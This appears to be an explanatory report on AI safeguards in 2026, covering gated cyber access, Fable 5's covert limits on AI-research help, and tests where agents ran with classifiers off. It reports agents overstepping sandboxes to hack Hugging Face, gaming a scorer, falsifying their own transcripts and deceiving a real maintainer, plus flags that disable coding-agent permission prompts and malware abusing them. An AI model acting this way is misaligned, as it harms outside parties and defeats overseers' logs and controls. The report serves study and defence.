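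Anthropic's tiers address part of the objection. A hospital's security team can get Defense Access without proving that it does penetration tests, and applicants for a higher tier can use a lower one they qualify for while they wait. Anthropic now aims to answer Defense Access applicants within two days, whereas in October its target for all applicants was seven business days. But two days is far too long for a team that applies after an attack has begun, so defenders need to apply beforehand. High demand has also pushed Red Team Access reviews past their two-week target, which supports the complaint about delay.

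Neither side has good figures on how often safeguards block real defensive work. Cisco Talos advises companies to measure their own refusal rates but gives none. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 wrongly refused 0.01% of harmless requests through the API, but these were single questions across 16 policy areas, and few defenders work that way. Results from Terminal-Bench, a set of practical coding tasks, are more informative. Safety classifiers interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, and Opus 4.8 finished those trials. The average score was 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, so the interruptions lowered results only modestly. Defenders who ask for exploits would probably see a larger drop, because Opus 4.8 is much worse at writing them.

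Anthropic has better evidence that the classifiers obstruct attackers who use Claude. It built an automated attacker that could break a forbidden task into small pieces and start again when blocked. This attacker completed 57% of a set of hacking tasks with Opus 4.8 under its default safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5.

The test can't show whether attackers just use other models. IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats* describes GLM-5.2 as on par with Mythos on benchmarks, but that doesn't show that it is as good at breaking into systems. If it is, gating does little to either side, because defenders can use GLM-5.2 too, as Hugging Face did. Gating still denies attackers something valuable if GLM-5.2 is worse at this. The objection to gating is strongest if attackers are better than ordinary security teams at running such models. Cisco Talos argues that most organisations lack the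 hardware and expertise, which is plausible for a small hospital but less so for a bank. WWT shares the objection but recommends applying to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes.

### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research

When Fable 5 came out, one of its safeguards worked without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage from the system card, which Anthropic has since replaced. If someone asked for help with frontier AI development, such as designing the systems that train large language models, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic named three methods:

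- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra or changed weights, which can make the model behave differently without retraining all of it.

Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other AI developers who might not have adequate safeguards. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The first figure understates the effect on those organisations. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, including all the affected requests, Fable 5 would have weakened about 30% of their answers. They probably sent more traffic than average, which would lower that share, but it could still have been large.

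Anthropic had disclosed the limits, but in one paragraph of a 319-page document. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model was incapable, had made a mistake or was being restricted. Someone comparing Fable 5 with another model on such tasks might have published a wrong result.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling" and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

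On 11 June, Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card and recorded the change in the card's changelog. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's announcement that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 starting that week. WinBuzzer mistakenly describes the hidden safeguard as a measure against distillation, but in the original passage Anthropic listed distillation among the areas where its safeguards were already visible.

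The restriction remains. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop refusing these requests altogether. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, defends Anthropic's right not to help competitors build frontier models and treats the secrecy as the mistake. The commentary's position is more convincing, because a researcher who sees a refusal can use another model.

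Hidden limits and hidden exemptions can both mislead customers, who may rely on answers that are worse than they look or on a filter that isn't running. In the system card, Anthropic calls the first version of this safeguard "runtime modification" of Claude's abilities. A provider could use the same kind of control to loosen a safeguard without telling anyone. The new version of Anthropic's safeguard gives API customers a refusal category that they can log. But they still have to trust Anthropic that nothing else is altering the answers, because a deliberately weakened answer can look just like an ordinary bad one.

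## Tests run with safeguards off: the incidents of 2026

AI companies also switch off cyber safeguards for their own researchers and trusted outside testers so they can find out what a model can do. In July 2026, agents in two such tests acted against real people and companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two weeks later, an agent being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to get malicious code into a public software project.

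### Why testers switch the filters off

If a classifier blocks a model's attempt to break into a company's network during a test, the tester can't tell whether the model could have succeeded. This matters because somebody may later get past the classifier with a jailbreak, steal the model's weights or get approval to use the model with fewer refusals.

In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says it estimates a model's maximum cyber ability by testing it without the classifiers used in its products. It uses the results to decide which safeguards the product needs. AISI can disable developers' classifiers because it is a trusted testing partner, and its *Incident Report* (2026) describes this as common practice.

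Investigators also sometimes need to use a model with its safeguards off. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the model's classifiers caused problems until OpenAI let the investigators work without them.

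A capability test is also a deployment, in a configuration that ordinary customers never get. The model runs on real computers with real tools, and OpenAI gave some agents far more computing time to reason than its products allow. With the classifiers off, the safety of people outside the test depends mainly on isolating the agents. Testers normally do this with a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep agents away from other systems.

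### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must write a working exploit for a given flaw in a program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without direct internet access. They could get software packages from Artifactory, a storage service inside OpenAI's research network.

Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. According to METR, agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in Artifactory and turned it into a message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

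Agents also found a way through Artifactory to the public internet. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, using flaws in the company's systems and login credentials that people had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets.

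METR thinks the agents broke into another company mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them, and they were trying to get around that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set it up.

### What was off, and who decided

METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both ran without three protections that OpenAI uses in its products:

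- Cyber classifiers detect and block dangerous hacking requests.
- Production system prompts tell the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.
- Auto-review has a second model check actions that need extra permissions before they run.

OpenAI's general reason for disabling safeguards is to make results reflect a model's true capabilities. That is a good reason to turn off the classifiers, since the task was to write exploits. It is a weaker reason to go without auto-review, because a reviewer can stop an agent from using a stranger's password while still letting it attack the program in its own sandbox.

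Some trained refusals were probably still in place, since METR understands that neither model was "helpful-only" (trained to comply with almost any request). But the agents' training didn't keep them within the limits of the task.

OpenAI describes testing without classifiers as its usual practice for both internal models and those it releases. It doesn't name a person or committee that approved the configuration for these runs. OpenAI's researchers could apparently rely on a standing practice, while a bank that wanted reduced refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol had to pass identity checks and have an administrator turn on the setting.

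### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI still had general security monitoring, which detected trouble well before the attack:

- In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around 26 May.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.
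- On 4 July, the agents' activity made Artifactory unavailable. Responders found that it was compromised at administrator level, took it offline and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. Agents reached the internet again the next day.
- On 19 July, another alert led to the investigation that connected the agents to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack three days earlier.

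Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand its importance in early July. But responders had identified it on 27 June. OpenAI needed a rule that such an alert stops the test until someone senior reviews it.

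It also lacked close monitoring of the agents themselves. OpenAI had software that read its models' chains of thought, the text in which they reason before acting, but had used it mainly on internal coding agents. OpenAI says the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, when it knew what to look for. The June alert also shows that a warning alone isn't enough.

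The records were good enough to reconstruct most of the attack, though agents had tampered with some of them. METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found at least 96 in which an agent had made the record show a false command or result. All of these cases were small experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts that contained the false entries. Testers should keep a separate log that agents can't access.

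### The UK institute's runs of 25 to 28 July

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Four days later, agents in AISI's test began acting outside their limits. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must find a protected piece of data. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and turned on internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would.

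AISI ran seven models 122 times in total and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 runs. The split by model follows from its figures:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Based on these figures, Mythos 5 appears to have gone out of bounds in about 21% of runs and Sol in about 3%, but the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one long effort by one Mythos 5 agent. It left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and later agents found and used them. The 19 actions are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often a model would go out of bounds elsewhere.

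In that effort, the agent invented several people and used them to press a real programmer to accept malicious code into an open-source project. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The programmer refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance stopped them. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considers this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person by an agent with no specific instructions to deceive.

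AISI gives four main factors in its own account of the cause:

- The agent kept trying new routes to its goal, including deceiving people.
- The task was hard, and faulty prompts in some runs led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.
- Internet access was open, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.
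- AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet.

OpenAI adds in its account of the runs that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't. The prompt didn't cover the rest of the internet. According to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, AISI's longer technical report also lists the disabled safeguards as a possible contributing factor. AISI doesn't yet know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or whether it thought they were part of the exercise.

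On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides the origin of traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that a second testing organisation reported more cases the same day.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

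In September, AISI published results from a test of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. Everything outside the agent's task was simulated in this test too. AISI found that Astra engaged more often than earlier OpenAI models in unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

A higher rate can reflect skill as well as a lack of restraint. Astra is better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may get further into an attack before it stops. Separate figures for each model's attempted and completed attacks would help distinguish skill from lack of restraint.

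OpenAI describes Astra as better behaved than Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's claim that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

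Both sets of results could be correct, because the tasks differ. OpenAI also acknowledges that its results are limited because a model may recognise that it is being tested. But AISI's result means that 0% can't be taken as Astra's general rate. Socket complains that OpenAI omitted the outside findings from its launch announcement, although it included them in the system card.

### Would the classifiers have prevented the harm?

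OpenAI and AISI don't report rerunning either July test with the classifiers on. AISI's September result compares different models, so it can't measure the effect of the classifiers. OpenAI offers three partial comparisons.

The first is that its production classifiers would have flagged the high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. This is unsurprising, since the test asks for exploits. The classifiers might well have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but only by blocking the test itself. The result doesn't show whether they can distinguish an attack inside the sandbox from one on a real company.

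OpenAI also created a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its ExploitGym task. In experiments that OpenAI calls preliminary, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level with the production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). The experiments test instructions and software rather than classifiers, but they suggest that testers could make agents much safer with the classifiers still off. OpenAI would need to show that the changes don't lower the agents' scores on the exploits they are supposed to write.

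OpenAI ran auto-review on recordings from the incident. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every recording tested. But a recording can't show what an agent would have done after being blocked, and these agents were unusually persistent in getting around obstacles.

METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it didn't investigate this, and the scope it agreed with OpenAI excluded how effective the safeguards were. The only experiments on this question are therefore OpenAI's own. The incidents don't prove that classifiers would have prevented the harm, though this seems likely for the attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that METR had earlier called for investigations of such incidents to establish which safeguards were active.

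### Separating the causes

Switching off the classifiers wasn't enough to cause either incident. They were off in all 122 of AISI's runs, and agents stayed within their limits in 112.

Isolation largely determined whether misbehaviour reached outsiders. OpenAI's isolation was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but it failed. AISI's sandbox protected AISI's own systems, and no agent tried to break out, but AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In AISI's September test, Astra's unsanctioned attacks harmed nobody because the targets were simulated.

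The models' behaviour is a separate cause, and OpenAI traces part of it to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward, which made such cheating more likely. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task but joined anyway.

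This behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests. In May, an agent completing a spreadsheet couldn't open the linked files because it had no internet access, so it tried to break through Artifactory. A company that turned its cyber classifiers back on only for hacking tests would have missed this attempt.

### Which compensating measures were missing

A compensating measure is a protection that substitutes for a safeguard while it is off. The table compares the July tests on five such measures that could have reduced the risk.

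| Measure | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Network limits | No direct internet access, but a shared service gave agents a way out | Open internet access |
| Live monitoring of agents | Not in place for these tests | None designed for the test |
| Clear rules for the agent | Only the intended flaw allowed | Targets named, but no rules for using the internet |
| Tasks that agents can solve | 198 of 898 never solved | Faulty prompts in some runs |
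| Stopping after an alert | Run continued after the June alert | All runs stopped within an hour |

Clear rules and solvable tasks take little effort to provide, but they only make misbehaviour less likely. OpenAI's agents spent days looking for ways around the rule about the intended flaw. Checking that the tasks could be solved might have helped more, since 93% of those discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. Network limits and live monitoring matter most because they can work even when an agent ignores its instructions.

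### What changed afterwards

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and, by 25 July, had stopped all training and use of the research model. It is adding two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk tests and extending chain-of-thought monitoring to them. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real one within another 30 minutes. It is also defining who may stop a test and who may approve its restart.

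OpenAI now says its safeguards for models as capable as Astra must cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people, both during development and before release.

AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges. It is also introducing live monitoring that can block actions, checking that tasks are solvable, and searching past tests for similar behaviour. METR is due to review the incident independently. In a post of 1 October, AISI said some of the security work still had to be done.

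Neither organisation's listed changes include keeping the classifiers on during capability tests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators ran into refusals after the attack, and that OpenAI has also given the company access to Daybreak.

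## Coding agents: flags that skip the permission prompt

The agents in the July 2026 tests ran in research environments, but many programmers run similar agents on their own laptops, which also hold their passwords and private files. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands to complete a task the programmer describes. The traditional safeguard is a permission prompt before each edit or command.

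Programmers can turn off permission prompts with a flag in the command that starts the agent or a line in a saved settings file. They don't have to apply first, as they would to get reduced cyber refusals from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What each mode allows

A permission setting controls whether the agent asks the user before acting, while a sandbox limits what a command can reach once it runs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes these as two separate settings in Codex. By default, Codex commands can write only to the current project and can't use the network. Claude Code has six permission modes, listed in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, and users can also turn on a separate sandbox for commands.

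| Tool and mode | What runs without asking a person | What still limits the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Reading files | A person approves most other actions |
| Claude Code, `acceptEdits` | Reading, plus edits and common file commands in the project | A person approves most other actions |
| Claude Code, `plan` | Reading, plus commands that a classifier approves | No edits until a person approves a plan |
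| Claude Code, `auto` | Almost everything the classifier allows | The classifier |
| Claude Code, `dontAsk` | Actions approved in advance | Claude Code refuses the rest |
| Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` | Almost everything | Rules that forbid particular commands, and a few prompts |
| Codex, read-only | Reading files | The sandbox, and a person approves the rest |
| Codex, Auto | Reading, edits and commands in the project | The sandbox, and a person approves anything outside it |
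| Codex, Auto-review | The same, plus requests that a reviewer model approves | The sandbox and the reviewer |
| Codex, full access | Everything | No sandbox and no prompts |

Codex users who only want to stop the prompts can set approvals to `never` and keep the sandbox. The `--yolo` flag removes both the prompts and the sandbox. It also switches Codex's web search from stored copies of pages to live ones, which gives attackers more opportunity to plant hidden instructions.

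Google's Gemini CLI, a terminal agent, also has a `--yolo` flag. When malware used the flag in August 2025, a default limit still kept the agent to the project's folders, which stopped some of the attacks described below.

Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag starts the bypass mode. Even in this mode, Claude Code asks before running a command that would delete the programmer's home directory, and refuses the command if nobody at the terminal answers within two minutes. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* lists a 2 October fix for deletions that ran without this prompt because they were inside a script. Anthropic has since added another switch, `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`, which removes this prompt too.

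The first time a user starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, Claude Code shows a warning and asks them to accept responsibility. If they accept, it saves the answer and skips the warning in later sessions. It shows no warning when a script runs it without a person present. OpenAI's guide marks full access as an elevated risk and "not recommended".

### Why people turn the prompts off

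A long task can involve dozens of permission prompts, and the agent does nothing while it waits. A programmer who goes to lunch may come back to find it stopped after two minutes to ask about a harmless command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But according to Hyrax, users reject 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual prompts. They may also reject a plan because they dislike the design, so the two rates measure different decisions.

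Anthropic got better evidence from a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced a routine request with a dangerous command. Hyrax reports that 143 testers, or 13.6%, caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Paid testers have less to lose than programmers working on their own computers, so the real rates may be higher. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was promoting an alternative to prompts. Still, a safeguard that misses most dangerous commands in a long session adds little protection, so turning it off removes less than the flag's name suggests.

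None of these figures show how many people use the bypass flags.

### The Nx attack

Nx is a set of software-building tools that programmers install from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. In August 2025, an attacker exploited a flaw in the project's automated workflows, stole a publishing credential and uploaded malicious versions. According to the Nx maintainers' advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *MAL-2025-41439* (2025), the first malicious version appeared at 6:32 p.m. Eastern time on 26 August. npm removed the main ones at 10:44 p.m.

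During installation, the malicious versions ran a script that collected passwords and other credentials and posted them publicly in the victim's own GitHub account. Some victims had never chosen to install Nx. They were affected when they opened the code editor VS Code, because an extension downloaded the newest version of Nx to check its version number.

*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, counts more than 1,700 users whose secrets leaked. The attacker then used stolen credentials to make more than 6,700 private code repositories public through at least 480 accounts.

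The script also looked for three AI tools on the victim's computer: Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q agent. It started any it found with permission prompts off and asked for a list of files that might contain something valuable. This step succeeded in under a quarter of cases, for several reasons:

- About half of the victims had none of the three tools.
- Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Refusals rose when the attacker described the job as a penetration test.
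- Gemini CLI's limit to the project's folders stopped almost a quarter of its runs.
- In many other runs, the agents searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets among the 20,000 files from the AI step, while the whole attack leaked more than 2,000. The malware therefore stole most of the secrets with ordinary code.

Some runs also failed because Claude Code still required approval for the bypass flag, presumably because the user had never accepted the warning. This requirement might not stop the same malware today, because the malware started Claude Code without an interactive session, and Anthropic now says no warning appears in that case.

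### The Amazon Q extension

A month earlier, an attacker had put malicious code into Amazon's Q extension for VS Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a GitHub credential had more access than it needed. The attacker used the credential to add the code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's automated process included it in version 1.84.0.

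The code ran when the extension started, but a syntax error stopped it from calling Amazon's command-line AI agent, according to *CVE-2025-8217 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws. AWS says the code changed nothing in customers' systems. It withdrew the affected version and released 1.85.0, but its bulletin doesn't include the number of installations.

### Any program can set the user's flag

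An operating system normally gives a program the same access as the person who runs it. The Nx script could therefore start Claude Code, without needing a password, with any flag the programmer could have used. A company that finds the bypass flag in its logs can't assume that the employee chose to use it.

The attack didn't need the flag, because the script could already read the victim's files and did so. Wiz thinks attackers use AI because it is flexible and may get past software that looks for known malicious code. Using AI also makes the attack less reliable, because the agent may be missing or misconfigured, or may refuse the request.

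Anthropic has closed some easier routes to the bypass mode. Claude Code ignores a request for it in a project's own settings, so a stranger's project can't use those settings to turn off prompts for a programmer who downloads it. Users can switch a running session to the bypass mode only if they enabled that mode at the start. In auto mode, the classifier also blocks the agent from launching a second agent without approval or a sandbox. But a line in the user's personal settings file can still turn on the bypass mode, and malware running as that user can normally write to the file.

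### Managed settings

Administrators can stop a company's programmers from using Claude Code's bypass mode by setting `permissions.disableBypassPermissionsMode` to `disable` in managed settings, which the company controls. They can block auto mode with a similar setting.

OpenAI (2026) describes a requirements file for its own staff that allows only the read-only and project-only sandboxes, which rules out full access. Users can't override the file. The company also blocks some websites and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

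Each of these controls covers only one product. About 15% of the Nx victims had at least two of the three AI tools, so a company that restricted only Claude Code could still have had an unrestricted copy of Gemini CLI on the same laptop. Freelancers and hobbyists usually have no administrator to set such rules.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox can protect files even if nobody approves the agent's commands. Anthropic tells people to use the bypass mode only in an isolated environment, such as a container (a closed-off area of a computer with its own files) without internet access. A flag passed to the agent can't give it access to files that the container doesn't have.

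The sandboxes built into the agents are easier to get around. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can by default retry it outside the sandbox, and in bypass mode it can do so without a prompt. Users have to turn on strict sandbox mode to prevent this. In Codex, `--yolo` turns off both the sandbox and the prompts.

Neither built-in sandbox would have contained the Nx script if a programmer installed the package in an ordinary terminal, because the script would have run outside the agent. Installing Nx in a container would have helped only if the container didn't also hold the programmer's credentials. OpenAI warns that a malicious project can steal anything available inside a container, including the login for Codex.

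### A second model in place of a person

Both companies now offer automatic review, in which a model approves or blocks the agent's actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team plans. By late November, it was the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, except in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

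In Claude Code's auto mode, most actions go through three steps:

1. Claude Code applies any rule the user has written to allow, block or ask about the action.
2. It allows reading and most edits inside the project without review.
3. It sends most remaining actions to the classifier, which blocks, for example, uploads of sensitive data, mass deletion in cloud storage and changes to live systems.

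When Claude Code itself sends the request, it leaves out what the agent has read in files and web pages, so instructions hidden there can't reach the classifier directly. The classifier does see the user's messages. If a programmer has written "don't push" (don't upload the changes yet), the classifier blocks attempts to push. But that instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so a written rule is safer.

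Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

Codex's reviewer is also fail-safe, since an action doesn't run if the review fails or takes too long. It examines only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as leaving the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what the reviewer should stop, including searches for credentials and destructive actions that are hard to undo. Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, has a similar feature. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, justifies it with the same argument that people no longer read prompts.

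### How often the reviewer misses something

The table shows four tests of Claude Code's auto mode. The first two results come from gu-log's (2026) summary of Anthropic's March 2026 figures. The third is from the test with paid testers, in which the classifier and the testers judged the same commands. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the fourth.

| What the test contained | Cases | Dangerous actions missed |
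|---|---|---|
| Real cases in which an agent went too far | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to steal data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands also shown to people | 1,053 | 11% |
| Ambiguous tasks in running computer systems | 128 | 81% |

The 17% represents about nine missed actions. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the true rate could be half or nearly double the reported one. But these cases were real agent actions, which makes them more informative than the 1,000 invented ones.

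Anthropic could have had fewer misses in March by accepting more interruptions. Its classifier has two stages. The first alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases and wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4%, or about 40 actions, but raised the misses to 17%. A company that handles medical records might prefer to use only the stricter first stage.

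The 81% is less of a contradiction than it looks, because the test used deliberately unclear cases and many of the risky actions never reached the classifier. The agent took those actions by editing files, which auto mode mostly allows inside a project. The result therefore reflects how much Anthropic lets through without consulting the classifier more than it reflects the classifier's judgement. A programmer whose project files control a live system should add rules that require approval for edits to them.

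The classifier did far better than the people in Anthropic's test, who missed 86% of the dangerous commands. It is a good replacement for prompts that nobody reads. But it is still worth stopping before a single risky operation, such as deleting a customer database, for review by a person who knows the system and has time to think. Anthropic also says that auto mode shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

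### OpenAI's move away from full access

Codex users previously had to choose between frequent permission prompts and full access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents automatic review as a third option. With it, Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. The automatic reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives.

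That approval rate is higher than the 97% for Claude Code's human users, and is just as poor a measure of review quality, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every action were safe. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review performed well on tests of dangerous actions. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face recordings supports this, though OpenAI ran that test too.

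In August 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI was pushing Codex users to switch from full access to Auto-review and promising more monitoring. A later guide from Inventive HQ still lists the `--yolo` flag, so OpenAI seems to have relied on persuasion. Full access remains available to people who run Codex in a container, where it makes sense, and to people who don't.

### Who can read and change the logs

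Claude Code saves a transcript of each session in the user's home folder. In auto mode, the classifier blocks the agent from writing to these files, but bypass mode has no such check. The user, or malware running as the user, can normally edit or delete the transcripts. They are useful for investigating an honest mistake, but they are weak evidence if someone had a reason to change them.

Codex can send its logs to a server that the company runs. The logs can include the user's prompts, approval decisions, command results, and websites that the network rules allowed or blocked. Enterprise and education customers can also get activity logs through OpenAI's compliance service. Editing the local files doesn't change entries that have already left the laptop.

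In OpenAI's example, however, the instruction to export logs is in the ordinary configuration file, not the one that holds the rules users can't override. A company should test whether an employee can turn the export off. It should also record which mode each session used, because an agent with full access doesn't ask for approval and so leaves no approval decisions in the log.

The Nx attack left many traces in places that employers don't monitor, such as employees' personal GitHub accounts. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations whose data had leaked, and most said they hadn't known about the leak until then.

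## xAI's Grok: a provider changes live behaviour for everyone

Staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, can change the chatbot Grok's answers for all users at once, whereas a bypass flag in Claude Code affects one programmer's sessions. People use Grok through its app and website, and on Musk's social network X, where they can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply.

In May and July 2025, changes to Grok's instructions led it to post offensive political material. Around the end of that year, users made sexualised pictures of real people with its image tools, and xAI restricted the tools in stages without taking them offline. xAI has since become a subsidiary of SpaceX and changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence.

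### How staff can edit a running chatbot

A chatbot's servers typically build new input for the model with each request. The code picks a text template, fills its gaps with details such as the date or the post the chatbot is answering, adds the user's question, and sends everything to the model. If an employee edits the template, or the code that picks and fills it, the next request uses the new version, but the model's weights and name stay the same.

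Developers usually test a new model before launch and publish some of the results. A prompt edit can go live without this kind of review because it looks like a small correction to a text file. If a company's controls are loose, one person with access to the live system can make the edit alone.

A reviewer has to test the model's answers with the new prompt as well as read the text. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". A sentence that looks harmless to a reviewer can therefore have effects nobody intended.

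### May 2025: an unauthorised edit

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt on X. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its internal policies.

Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about something else. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who wanted to confirm baseball player Max Scherzer's salary and got an explanation of the genocide claim and an anti-apartheid song.

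The behaviour lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI gave the time of the edit but not the time its staff noticed the problem, so outsiders can't work out how long it took them to notice. Somebody also deleted many of the replies, which kept more people from seeing them but removed evidence. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining what had happened.

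xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) adds that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. If both explanations are true, employees got around xAI's controls twice in about three months, which suggests that the controls were weak.

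The company promised three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review and comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review.
- It would monitor Grok's answers round the clock to respond faster to problems that its automated systems missed.

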